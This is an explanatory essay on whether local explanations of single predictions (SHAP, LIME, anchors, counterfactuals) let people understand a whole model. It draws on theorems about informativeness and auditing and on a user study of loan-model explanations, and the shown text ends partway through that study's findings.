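# Testing whether people understand a whole model from explanations of single predictions

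## What is a local explanation, and what is understanding a whole model?

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of its methods explain one prediction at a time, such as the score a bank's model gives a loan application. People usually read a handful of these explanations and form a view of the whole model, which can be wrong even when every explanation was accurate. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives an example from a model that predicts the sentiment of reviews. The model labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and a locally accurate explanation attributes part of that result to the word "not". A reader who applies this explanation to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to make the prediction more positive there too.

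A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. A large neural network is a black box even if a company publishes all its weights, because nobody can tell why it gave an output by reading millions of multiplications. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave its output on one particular input. Global understanding is knowing how the model behaves across its inputs well enough to anticipate cases one has not yet seen.

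Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) make a similar distinction in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Global interpretability means knowing which patterns are present in general, such as the features that govern galaxy formation, while local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, suggests that the difference may be one of kind as well as scope. It proposes that explaining a single prediction gives people what philosophers call "understanding-why", whereas a simplified stand-in for the whole model helps them understand the model as an object, and that the two may depend on different mental abilities. If so, understanding many single predictions does not automatically lead to understanding the whole model.

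### What the common methods return

Feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a borrower will default, and uses only two facts: missed payments and years in the current job. Its average output over all applicants, the baseline, is 0.30. For one applicant the output is 0.45. An additive attribution splits up the difference, with +0.20 for the missed payments and −0.05 for the years in the job:

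$$0.30 + 0.20 - 0.05 = 0.45$$

The sum accounts for this applicant's score completely. It leaves open what the same missed payments would do to anybody else's.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, is one way of arriving at such numbers. The method starts at the baseline, reveals the features one by one, and records how far the expected output moves at each step. When features interact or depend on one another, the order of revealing them matters, so SHAP averages over all orders. In the loan example the steps might look like this:

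| Order of revealing | Missed payments | Years in job | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments first | +0.25 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Job first | +0.15 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Average | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The averages are Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive attribution has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are. The theorem assumes a rule for what the model would output with a feature unknown, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of rule matters. Two programs that use different rules can both compute Shapley values correctly and still give different numbers for the same applicant.

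*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model around the input. LIME makes altered copies of the input (for a text, copies with words removed), runs the black box on each, and fits the linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most. The reader gets a short list of features with weights, which had six or ten words in the paper's text experiments with people. Unlike SHAP values, these weights need not add up to the output.

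An anchor is a condition on the input that nearly fixes the output. For "This movie is not bad" the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad": keep those two words, vary the rest, and the label stays positive at least 95 per cent of the time. Formally, a rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ is an anchor if

$$\mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\left[\mathbb{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right] \ge \tau,$$

where $f$ is the model, $z$ runs over altered inputs that satisfy $A$, and $\tau$ is the threshold, here 0.95. The figure depends on how the method generates the alterations. For text, it swaps in similar words of the same part of speech, and the 95 per cent concerns sentences of that sort.

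A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different, desired output. The loan applicant might learn that her score would have fallen below the bank's limit if she had missed one payment instead of three. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them, or alter future ones. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) point out that the explanation lists the features that have to change but doesn't show how important they are to the model.

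Each of these results concerns one input, but from early on researchers have wanted to use them to understand the whole model. The LIME paper proposes building global understanding by showing users several representative predictions, each with its explanation, and includes a procedure for picking them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise presents local attributions as a way to understand which features matter globally. Yet the LIME paper also warns that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". A feature can matter a great deal across the data but hardly at all near one input, or the other way round.

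### Faithfulness and understandability

People can form a wrong picture of a model because an explanation is wrong about the model, or because they draw a false general conclusion from a correct explanation. Faithfulness, or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Understandability is how easily and reliably people can draw true general conclusions from explanations. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) argue that researchers have worked hard on faithfulness and mostly overlooked understandability. Their paper, *EXSUM*, proposes a way to turn general claims about a model into rules that one can score.

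At one extreme, the most correct explanation of an output is the literal trace of the computation, with every multiplication in order, but no one could learn anything from reading it. At the other extreme, an attribution that assigns zero to every feature is easy to understand, but its claim that no feature matters is false.

In the loan example, we can detect the second extreme with simple arithmetic, since 0.30 plus nothing is not 0.45. But a wrong explanation can still pass this check. If we swap the two contributions, so that the missed payments get −0.05 and the years in the job get +0.20, the total is still 0.45. The explanation is as easy to read as before, but it now gets both features wrong.

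Practical explanations lie between the extremes, where Zhou and colleagues expect that describing a model through convenient concepts, such as how positive a word is, makes the explanation easier to understand but somewhat less correct. Some popular quality criteria favour understandability over correctness. Many researchers want similar inputs to have similar explanations, which makes patterns easier to spot but can conflict with faithfulness. For example, if a decision tree splits first on whether a feature exceeds 3, inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use entirely different features. When they do, a faithful method has to return two very different explanations. Agreement with human expectation has the same problem, because people find it easy to follow an attribution that highlights the words they would have picked themselves, even though the model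 may be using something else.

Whether a model can be understood also depends on the reader. A linear model is a standard example of a simple model, but the LIME paper notes that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to see why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and people who test explanation methods need something they can measure. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, therefore describe it through abilities: a person who understands a system can do certain things with regard to it, and an experimenter can check whether they can. Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants, and they sort the abilities into six clusters:

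- Recognising: knowing that the output "10" means tenth place.
- Assessing: judging whether that rank is adequate or unreasonable.
- Predicting: anticipating how the system will rank a given application.
- Intervening: bringing about a chosen result, for instance by adding to an application the information that will raise its rank.
- Explaining: giving the causes of a rank, or describing how the system's parts produce it.
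- Designing: specifying the components of such a system and how they fit together.

The list runs roughly from easy to demanding, though a person may have a later ability without an earlier one.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a study of requirements for self-explainable systems, formalizes this account: a person understands something if and only if they have at least one of the abilities. This condition is too weak for understanding a whole model. A hiring manager who can only read the rank meets it but has no idea how the system behaves.

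Global understanding requires more than that. Someone who has it should be able to state what drives the outputs, predict the output on new cases, foresee the effect of a change to the input, and recognise where their own knowledge ends. The list above has no cluster for the last ability, but there is a good case for including it. In the anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues define "human precision" as the share of correct predictions among the cases where a person feels confident. Someone who declines to guess on half the cases and gets the rest right scores higher than someone who guesses confidently on all of them and gets a third wrong. Anchors suit this ability well. If a rule requires "not" and "bad" and a sentence lacks either word, the reader knows that the rule does not apply and that they cannot tell what the model will do. Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that genuine understanding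 of an explanation includes recognising what it leaves unspecified.

Prediction is the easiest of these abilities to test in an experiment, and Doshi-Velez and Kim described two ways to do it. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, even where the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, as they first described it, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give some other output. Later researchers have mostly reversed this second task. Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gives people a changed input and asks what the model will do with it, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also defines counterfactual simulation this way. The reversed task tests prediction, whereas the original tests what Speith and colleagues call intervening,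 because the person works back from a wanted output to the change needed to produce it.

*A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) recommends both kinds of simulation because they test an explanation's faithfulness and much of its intelligibility together. But when people fail, the score alone does not show whether the explanation was wrong or they misunderstood it.

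*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) raises a more basic objection. It argues that a person can observe a process and replicate it without understanding it. Speith and colleagues answer that the abilities they mean do not include parroting or lucky guessing, and that a careful experimenter can detect these by asking people to reformulate an explanation or to make predictions over a range of counterfactual cases. They concede that abilities may still be a fallible proxy for understanding in a demanding philosophical sense. This matters little where the goal is to anticipate a model's behaviour, since prediction tests measure that ability. Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports because a person can feel that they understand without having any of the relevant abilities.

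### Three uses that call for general conclusions

Zhou and colleagues go through three common uses of local explanations and find a general question behind each.

One is the search for spurious cues, features that accompany the right answer in the data without any real connection to it. In their example, most of the COVID-19 images in a collection of chest X-rays come from one hospital and carry its watermark, so a model can reach high accuracy by detecting the watermark. An attribution on a single X-ray may highlight the watermark, but anyone who wants to use the model needs to know whether it will respond to the watermark on any image that has it.

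In the LIME paper, students judged a whole classifier from ten of its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed the ten predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number of students who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier to work well in the real world fell from 10 to 3. Most of the students judged the classifier correctly after seeing the explanations, but the experimenters had deliberately built it around one crude pattern, and they report no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations.

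Judging whether a model is fair also takes more than one explanation. If gender has a large attribution in one loan application, a lender has reason to suspect discrimination, and if the attribution is tiny, the lender may feel reassured. Zhou and colleagues treat both observations as exploratory, because showing that the model does or doesn't discriminate requires a population of cases. The understanding needed also depends on who is asking. In the hiring example of Speith and colleagues, a rejected applicant needs to assess what led to her own rejection, while an outside auditor needs to predict whether the system will keep meeting a chosen standard of fairness across applicants.

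People also hope to learn from models. A model that detects early cancer on CT scans better than doctors may be using signs that doctors don't know about, and attributions drawn onto the scans could help doctors find them. Doctors would then look for those signs in new patients, so a finding that holds for only one scan would not help them.

Zhou and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that people "invariably" derive general understanding from local explanations. An applicant who contests a refusal may care only about her own case, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest local interpretability for that situation, where someone needs a justification for a specific decision. But people can easily start to rely on an explanation beyond the single case. Wachter and colleagues also wanted counterfactual explanations to help people alter future decisions. An applicant who clears her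 missed payments and applies again next year is relying on the model to behave then as the explanation indicated. By then her years in the job will also have changed, so the explanation did not cover her new application.

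## Why can correct local explanations leave the model unknown?

The problem appears even in a model with just two yes/no features, which outputs 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. With 1 meaning present and 0 meaning absent, the possible inputs are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If all four are equally likely, the average output is 0.5, which is SHAP's baseline.

At (1,0) the output is 1. If SHAP reveals feature 1 first, the expected output stays at 0.5, because half of the inputs with feature 1 also have feature 2. Revealing that feature 2 is absent then raises the expected output to 1, so feature 2 gets +0.5 and feature 1 gets 0. In the other order these values swap, so averaging over both orders gives each feature +0.25. At (1,1) the output is 0, and the same calculation gives each feature −0.25.

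| Input | Output | Attribution of feature 1 | Attribution of feature 2 | Output after switching feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

All four explanations are correct, but someone who has seen only the one for (1,0) might conclude that feature 1 raises the output. That is true at (1,0), where removing feature 1 takes the output from 1 to 0, but not at (1,1), where removing it takes the output from 0 to 1. Averaging over all the inputs is even more misleading, because it gives feature 1 an attribution of zero even though switching it always changes the output.

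The features interact, which means that the effect of feature 1 depends on feature 2. SHAP splits the joint effect evenly, and a reader cannot see from the numbers +0.25 and +0.25 that there was a joint effect at all. Compare a model that simply adds up its features:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=0.5+0.5\,x_1-0.5\,x_2$$

At (1,0) this model also outputs 1, its average output is also 0.5, and SHAP again gives each feature +0.25. But feature 1 raises this model's output by 0.5 whether or not feature 2 is present, whereas in the original model, adding feature 1 when feature 2 is present lowers the output by 1. Someone who saw only the output and the explanation at (1,0) could not tell which model produced them.

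### How far an explanation reaches

Decision trees have a related problem, even though their explanations can be exact. A bank might use the tree from the previous section that splits first at 3, with loan size in multiples of monthly income as the feature. Below the split, the tree uses only missed payments, and above it, only years in the current job. Two applicants have no missed payments and one year in their jobs. The tree approves the one who asks for 2.99 times her monthly income, because she has missed no payments, and refuses the one who asks for 3.01 times his, because he has less than two years in his job. Their explanations share only the split on loan size.

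Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, treat the path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf as a local explanation. They point out that people can understand a small tree as a whole, while in a large tree of modest depth they can still follow the path for any one prediction. As a tree gets deeper, the number of paths can grow much faster than their length. A tree of depth ten can have 1,024 paths, each with at most ten conditions.

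A path does have one big advantage over a list of attributions, which is that anyone can check whether it applies to another applicant. Dasgupta and colleagues build their account of faithfulness around this. They define two measures for an explanation $e(x)$ of a prediction $f(x)$, both of which depend on how often different inputs $x'$ occur:

$$\text{consistency}(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\big)$$

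$$\text{sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\big)$$

Their example is a classifier that names the habitat in a photograph. It labels one picture "savannah", with the explanation "contains a zebra". For perfect consistency, every picture with that explanation must get the label "savannah". Sufficiency is more demanding because every picture that contains a zebra must get the label, even if its explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

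Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its attributions and the baseline add up to the output, so inputs with the same attributions must have the same output. In the two-feature model, for example, (1,0) and (0,1) have the same attributions and the same output. LIME isn't perfectly consistent, because two documents can have the same simplified representation and get the same linear model while the classifier labels them differently.

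But consistency does little to help a reader predict new cases, because applying it to a new input requires the SHAP values for that input, and computing those already requires running the model on it. Sufficiency is closer to what the reader needs, but it is undefined until someone specifies which inputs the explanation applies to, and a list of SHAP values doesn't include that information. Suppose the reader of the explanation for (1,0) assumes that it applies wherever feature 1 is present. Half of those inputs have an output of 1, so the sufficiency is 0.5, which is no better than guessing at random.

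### What an explanation rules out

Another way to judge an explanation is to ask which models it rules out. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of all the models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth three. The reader then learns the prediction at one input $x_0$, which leaves only the models that agree with it:

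$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

Next comes the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$. Now the reader can also discard every model that would have received a different explanation at this input:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

A test that only requires an explanation to rule out some models is too lenient. Decision trees are flat almost everywhere, so a tree's gradient, the slope of its output in each feature, is nearly always zero. Learning that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly through $x_0$, which tells the reader little about the tree. Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether the set of models still possible is less complex than before the explanation, and they measure complexity with a standard tool from learning theory.

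Rademacher complexity is a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains. Draw $n$ inputs at random and toss a coin for each, labelling it +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then pick the function in the set that matches these meaningless labels best, and record how well it does. The average over many repetitions is the complexity:

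$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the inputs and the $\sigma_i$ are the coin tosses. A set with only one function has complexity zero, because the one function will match random labels as often as it misses them. If the functions can take any values between −1 and 1 and can fit every labelling, the complexity is 1. An explanation is informative if it lowers this number:

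$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

The two-feature model is small enough to work this out by hand, with $n=1$. Suppose the reader knows that the outputs can only be 0 or 1. Of the sixteen such models, eight output 1 at (1,0). If the random input is (1,0), all eight output 1, so the scores for heads and tails cancel out. For any other input, some of the eight output 1 and others output 0, so the best match scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, or 0.5 on average. Averaging over the four inputs gives a complexity of 0.375. Only one of the eight, the original model, has SHAP values of +0.25 and +0.25 at (1,0). Knowing these values therefore reduces the complexity to zero, and a reader who did the algebra would know the whole model from one explanation.

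If the outputs can instead be anything between 0 and 1, the prediction alone still leaves a complexity of 0.375, but the explanation only reduces it to 0.25. Across the remaining models, which include the additive model from earlier, the effect of adding feature 1 when feature 2 is present ranges from lowering the output by 1 to raising it by 0.5. The explanation is still informative by the definition, yet the reader can't even tell the direction of the effect. Informativeness is therefore a weak requirement. Günther and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and their main finding is that popular methods often fail to meet it.

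### Which methods fail, and what restores the information

In the results of the version dated September 2025, the usual explanations are not informative when the reader allows for very flexible models, but they become informative once the reader can assume some limit on how complicated the model is.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
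| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose gradient has limited size and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 | a decision tree of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | a tree up to a fixed depth, or a function with a fixed limit on its steepness |

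Most of these results assume that outputs have upper and lower limits and that the features vary continuously. The limit on steepness in the last row is called Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between two inputs. In that case the reader must learn the model's score at the counterfactual as well as its label.

The proof for gradients is the easiest to follow. It starts with a differentiable function that agrees with the prediction at $x_0$ and fits the coin-toss labels of the random inputs as well as possible. This function's gradient at $x_0$ probably differs from the one in the explanation, but we can bend the function until the gradients match, within a region around $x_0$ so small that it contains none of the random inputs. The function now has the right prediction and gradient, and it fits the labels exactly as well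 as before. Since this always works, the explanation hasn't reduced the complexity at all. The bends must be very sharp, so the proof still works when the size of the gradient is limited, and breaks down only when there is also a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

SHAP explanations can also leave the model unknown, even though SHAP averages over large parts of the input space. The SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. With two continuous features, those inputs form a cross through $x_0$, and a randomly drawn input has zero probability of landing on it. A deep enough tree can fit every random label with leaves too small to touch the cross, and still have the right values on the cross and the right average. Günther and colleagues show that the problem remains for sums of one-feature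 trees of unlimited depth, even though those models have no interactions and SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to the prediction exactly.

Some explanations are informative even for very flexible models. A perfect anchor is a rule under which the label never changes, so if the rule covers a region that has some probability of occurring, the reader learns the label for that whole region rather than a single point. The nearest possible counterfactual also tells the reader about a region, because every input closer to the original must have the original label. However, practical programs search for a nearby input with a different label and don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

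A developer could also add information to an ordinary explanation. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius $r$, a rate $\delta$, and a guarantee that inside the radius the explanation changes by at most $\delta$ times the distance between two inputs. Gradients with this added information are informative for all differentiable functions with a limited gradient, while gradients alone are not. The bank would tell the applicant her attribution and guarantee a limit on how much it could differ for similar applicants.

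### Predicting the effect of a change

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation carries any information. People usually have a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study such questions for attribution methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. In a linear method, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

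Bilodeau and colleagues set the problem up as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises as a feature increases and that it falls. The user must choose between them from the attributions alone. A good test must identify both kinds of model correctly. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "falling" with probability $p$ will be right about falling models with probability $p$ and about rising ones with probability $1-p$. The paper proves that for a moderately rich class of models, no way of reading SHAP values or Integrated Gradients can guarantee better results than this kind of guessing.

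A model with a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose a score for the risk of default depends only on age, peaks at 25, falls steadily after that, and averages 0.30. A 30-year-old applicant has a score of 0.45. The attributions must add up to the difference from the average, so age gets +0.15. Yet growing older would lower her score. The attribution compares her with the average applicant and doesn't show how her score would change if her age changed a little. For the same reason, a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the score.

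People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who used Shapley values to decide which eligibility criteria a clinical trial could drop. Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival, but the theorem does not support that inference.

The richness condition requires the class to contain enough piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units meet it. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods work correctly on linear models. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients when the question is about a very small change, because the gradient is by definition the answer. This is consistent with the result of Günther and colleagues. The slope at one point is a true and sometimes useful fact, but without further assumptions it doesn't tell us how the model behaves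 at any other point.

### Putting many explanations together

Perhaps people could make up for the weakness of single explanations by collecting many of them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a group of users, or an outside auditor, who pool the decisions and explanations they have received from a company they don't trust. For example, job applicants might compare the reasons for their rejections. The auditors want to know whether the explanations match what the model does, but they can't run the model on inputs of their own choosing.

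In this setting, an explanation at $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around the input and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to imitate the model $f$ inside the region. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region for which the imitation is wrong:

$$L(x)=\Pr\big(g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\big)$$

The auditors choose how much error they can accept and try to estimate how many explanations exceed it. To check an applicant's explanation, they need other applicants in the same region. If the region covers one applicant in 10,000, a pool of 10,000 will contain about one person to check it against. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the data in the smallest region the locality, $\lambda$. They prove that the amount of data an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and that about this much is enough.

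So what people can learn about the model depends on how large the regions are, and with many features they can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres with nearly equal radii, and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. A point on the outer sphere is explained with a linear classifier that holds inside a ball around the point. A flat boundary can't follow the curve of the spheres across a large ball, and a small ball contains hardly any data. With $d$ features, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, which for 20 features is less than one input in a billion.

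The lower bound on the data is a worst case, since for any auditor there is some model and some set of explanations that will defeat them. *XAudit* (2022) studies auditors who use explanations to decide what to ask a model. It reports that explanations may help very little in the worst case, but that in experiments every type of explanation significantly reduced the average number of queries. Unlike the auditors in the lower bound, these auditors can query the model, so they don't have to wait for a suitable applicant. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect that anchors can be useful and possible to audit on tables with few features.

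Their results don't cover SHAP, because they found it unclear which region SHAP values describe. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, by contrast, shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, can all count as approximations of the model in some neighbourhood. They differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error. This clarifies how the methods compute their numbers, but it doesn't give the reader a region where it is safe to rely on them.

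Günther and colleagues' argument about many explanations also has a gap. They write that if each of $m$ explanations is non-informative, the whole set must be too, but this does not follow in general. If two people each toss a coin, seeing one coin gives no hint about whether the two match, but seeing both shows whether they do. The claim is still plausible for gradients, because one can bend a function in a hundred tiny regions as easily as in one, but it needs a separate proof for other methods. Günther and colleagues accept that many explanations could support a general conclusion when each carries some information, and they leave the question of how many are needed to future work.

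### Trained networks and real data

None of these theorems is about a particular trained model. Every trained decision tree has a finite depth, and a reader who knows a limit on that depth is in the favourable column of the table above. But the gain may be tiny. The proof for SHAP on trees of depth $K$ uses at least $2^K$ random inputs to detect any drop in complexity, or over a million for a depth of 20. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition only separates some information from none, and that they cannot yet determine how smooth or shallow a model must be for its explanations to be useful in practice.

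The title of their paper is also a little misleading, because the results depend on what the reader knows about the model, not on how simple it is. Suppose the bank's model is linear, but an applicant knows only that it is differentiable. The gradient describes the model's behaviour everywhere, but by the definition it is not informative for her, because she cannot know that the slope stays the same elsewhere. If the bank truthfully told her that the model was linear, the gradient and the prediction would give her the whole model.

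Günther and colleagues point to accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so neural networks can be both useful and smooth enough for their gradients to be informative. Other researchers have found that the gradients of networks trained to withstand small disturbances are often easy for people to interpret, while those of ordinary networks tend to look like noise. These observations fit the theory well, but readers benefit only if someone establishes the limits for the network in question and discloses them.

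Bilodeau and colleagues offer more direct evidence about ordinary trained models. They tested complete and linear methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that the methods can fail on average as well as in the worst case. This suggests that the theorem is relevant to models people actually train, not only to strange functions.

Real data can weaken or strengthen the theoretical results. The SHAP proof relies on random inputs never sharing an exact value with $x_0$. Inputs with yes/no features often share values, and in the two-feature model one explanation could even identify the whole function. But real features often depend on one another, so the data cover only a small part of the input space. The usual version of SHAP replaces features independently, so it also uses the model's outputs for combinations that never occur. Günther and colleagues give an example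 in which two features are always equal. Changing the model only where those features differ can alter the SHAP values without changing any prediction on real data.

An explanation can also be good enough for one population but not another. Dasgupta and colleagues mention an animal classifier whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be reasonable in North America but not in Australia. Their measures would have to be estimated again if the system were used in a new place, even if the model and its explanations stayed the same.

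Anyone who can run the model can instead decide exactly what they want to know and query it repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and find that it can beat many complicated attribution methods. For instance, to learn whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark, one can add the watermark to many images and see whether the outputs change. Four queries cover every possible input to the two-feature model. But a model with 30 yes/no features has more than a billion possible inputs, so people will usually have to settle for a general claim about it and measure how well the claim holds on the inputs that actually occur.

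## What do people conclude about a model from a few explanations?

People often believe they know how something works until they have to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After writing their explanations, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the illusion.

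*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know things they can easily look up. A lender with a table of SHAP values on the screen may likewise feel they understand the model.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce the illusion of explanatory depth. They expected this because people who can name a system's main parts often assume they understand all of it. Someone who knows which features a model uses, and has seen their effects on a few predictions, may feel able to follow every prediction, even though the attributions don't show how the features interact.

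### Learning a loan model from SHAP values

Participants acted as private lenders on a crowd lending platform. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risks. Red cells marked feature values that raised the risk above the baseline of 32 per cent, blue cells marked values that lowered it, and stronger colours meant larger SHAP values. Participants could also draw another 16 requests, or invent a request and see the model's prediction. Five of the features had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so there were 384 possible inputs, and a single table showed at most about 4 per cent of them.

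Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people from a university mailing list, each on a video call with a moderator, and with 107 crowd workers who took part online on their own. Most people in both groups had no practical knowledge of AI. The crowd workers first spent time with a table of predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the SHAP table, described in writing how the model worked, and predicted its output on new requests. Finally, they saw their answers next to the model's, with the SHAP values for each request.

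After every stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 1 meant they could name the features and what the model predicts, 4 meant they knew the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they knew how much each feature value mattered and how the values interacted.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | (stage not used) | 4.33 |
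| exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose the predicted risk of a request from five ranges, and in the other two they picked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. Participants with a moderator averaged 2.85 and online participants 2.66, so they had learned something about the model, but only enough to get about one more answer right than by guessing.

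The moderated group's ratings fell significantly after the writing task, as in the original experiments, and again after the test results. Online, only the test results caused a significant drop, with 67 per cent of participants lowering their rating. Neither group realised how little they knew from making predictions. The online participants were also more confident in their answers, although they did slightly worse and had explored the SHAP table for only 3.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group. Chromik and colleagues think that the online participants relied on quick impressions and so did not notice the gaps in their understanding. This is plausible, but the researchers also recruited the two groups differently, and only the moderated group had someone watching.

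The study shows that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after being tested. It is weaker evidence that their first ratings were too high. A person who gave a rating of 4 claimed only to know which features mattered more than others, and could be right about that but still unable to place a request in the correct 20-point range. Some of the final drop may also reflect disappointment at a low score.

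The study also doesn't show that SHAP caused the illusion. The online participants rated themselves 4.33 before they saw any explanation. The rise to 4.75 was statistically significant, but by then they had spent more time with the table as well as seen the explanations. Everyone who took the prediction test had seen SHAP values, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped or misled them.

### How participants built their general picture

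Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked. One scanned the columns for "global heuristics that always apply". Another sorted the table, quickly drew new samples, and soon concluded that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else. After a few more samples, he found a request that contradicted this.

Participants reasoned mostly from outliers like this one. They copied an unusual request into the simulation tool and changed one value at a time, or compared two requests to find out why the predictions differed. All six realised that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. Some remembered only fragments of the model, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are a high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the risk. Some assumed that a feature's effect always goes in the same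 direction, so that if two dependents lower the risk, three should lower it further. When they found exceptions, they judged the model illogical.

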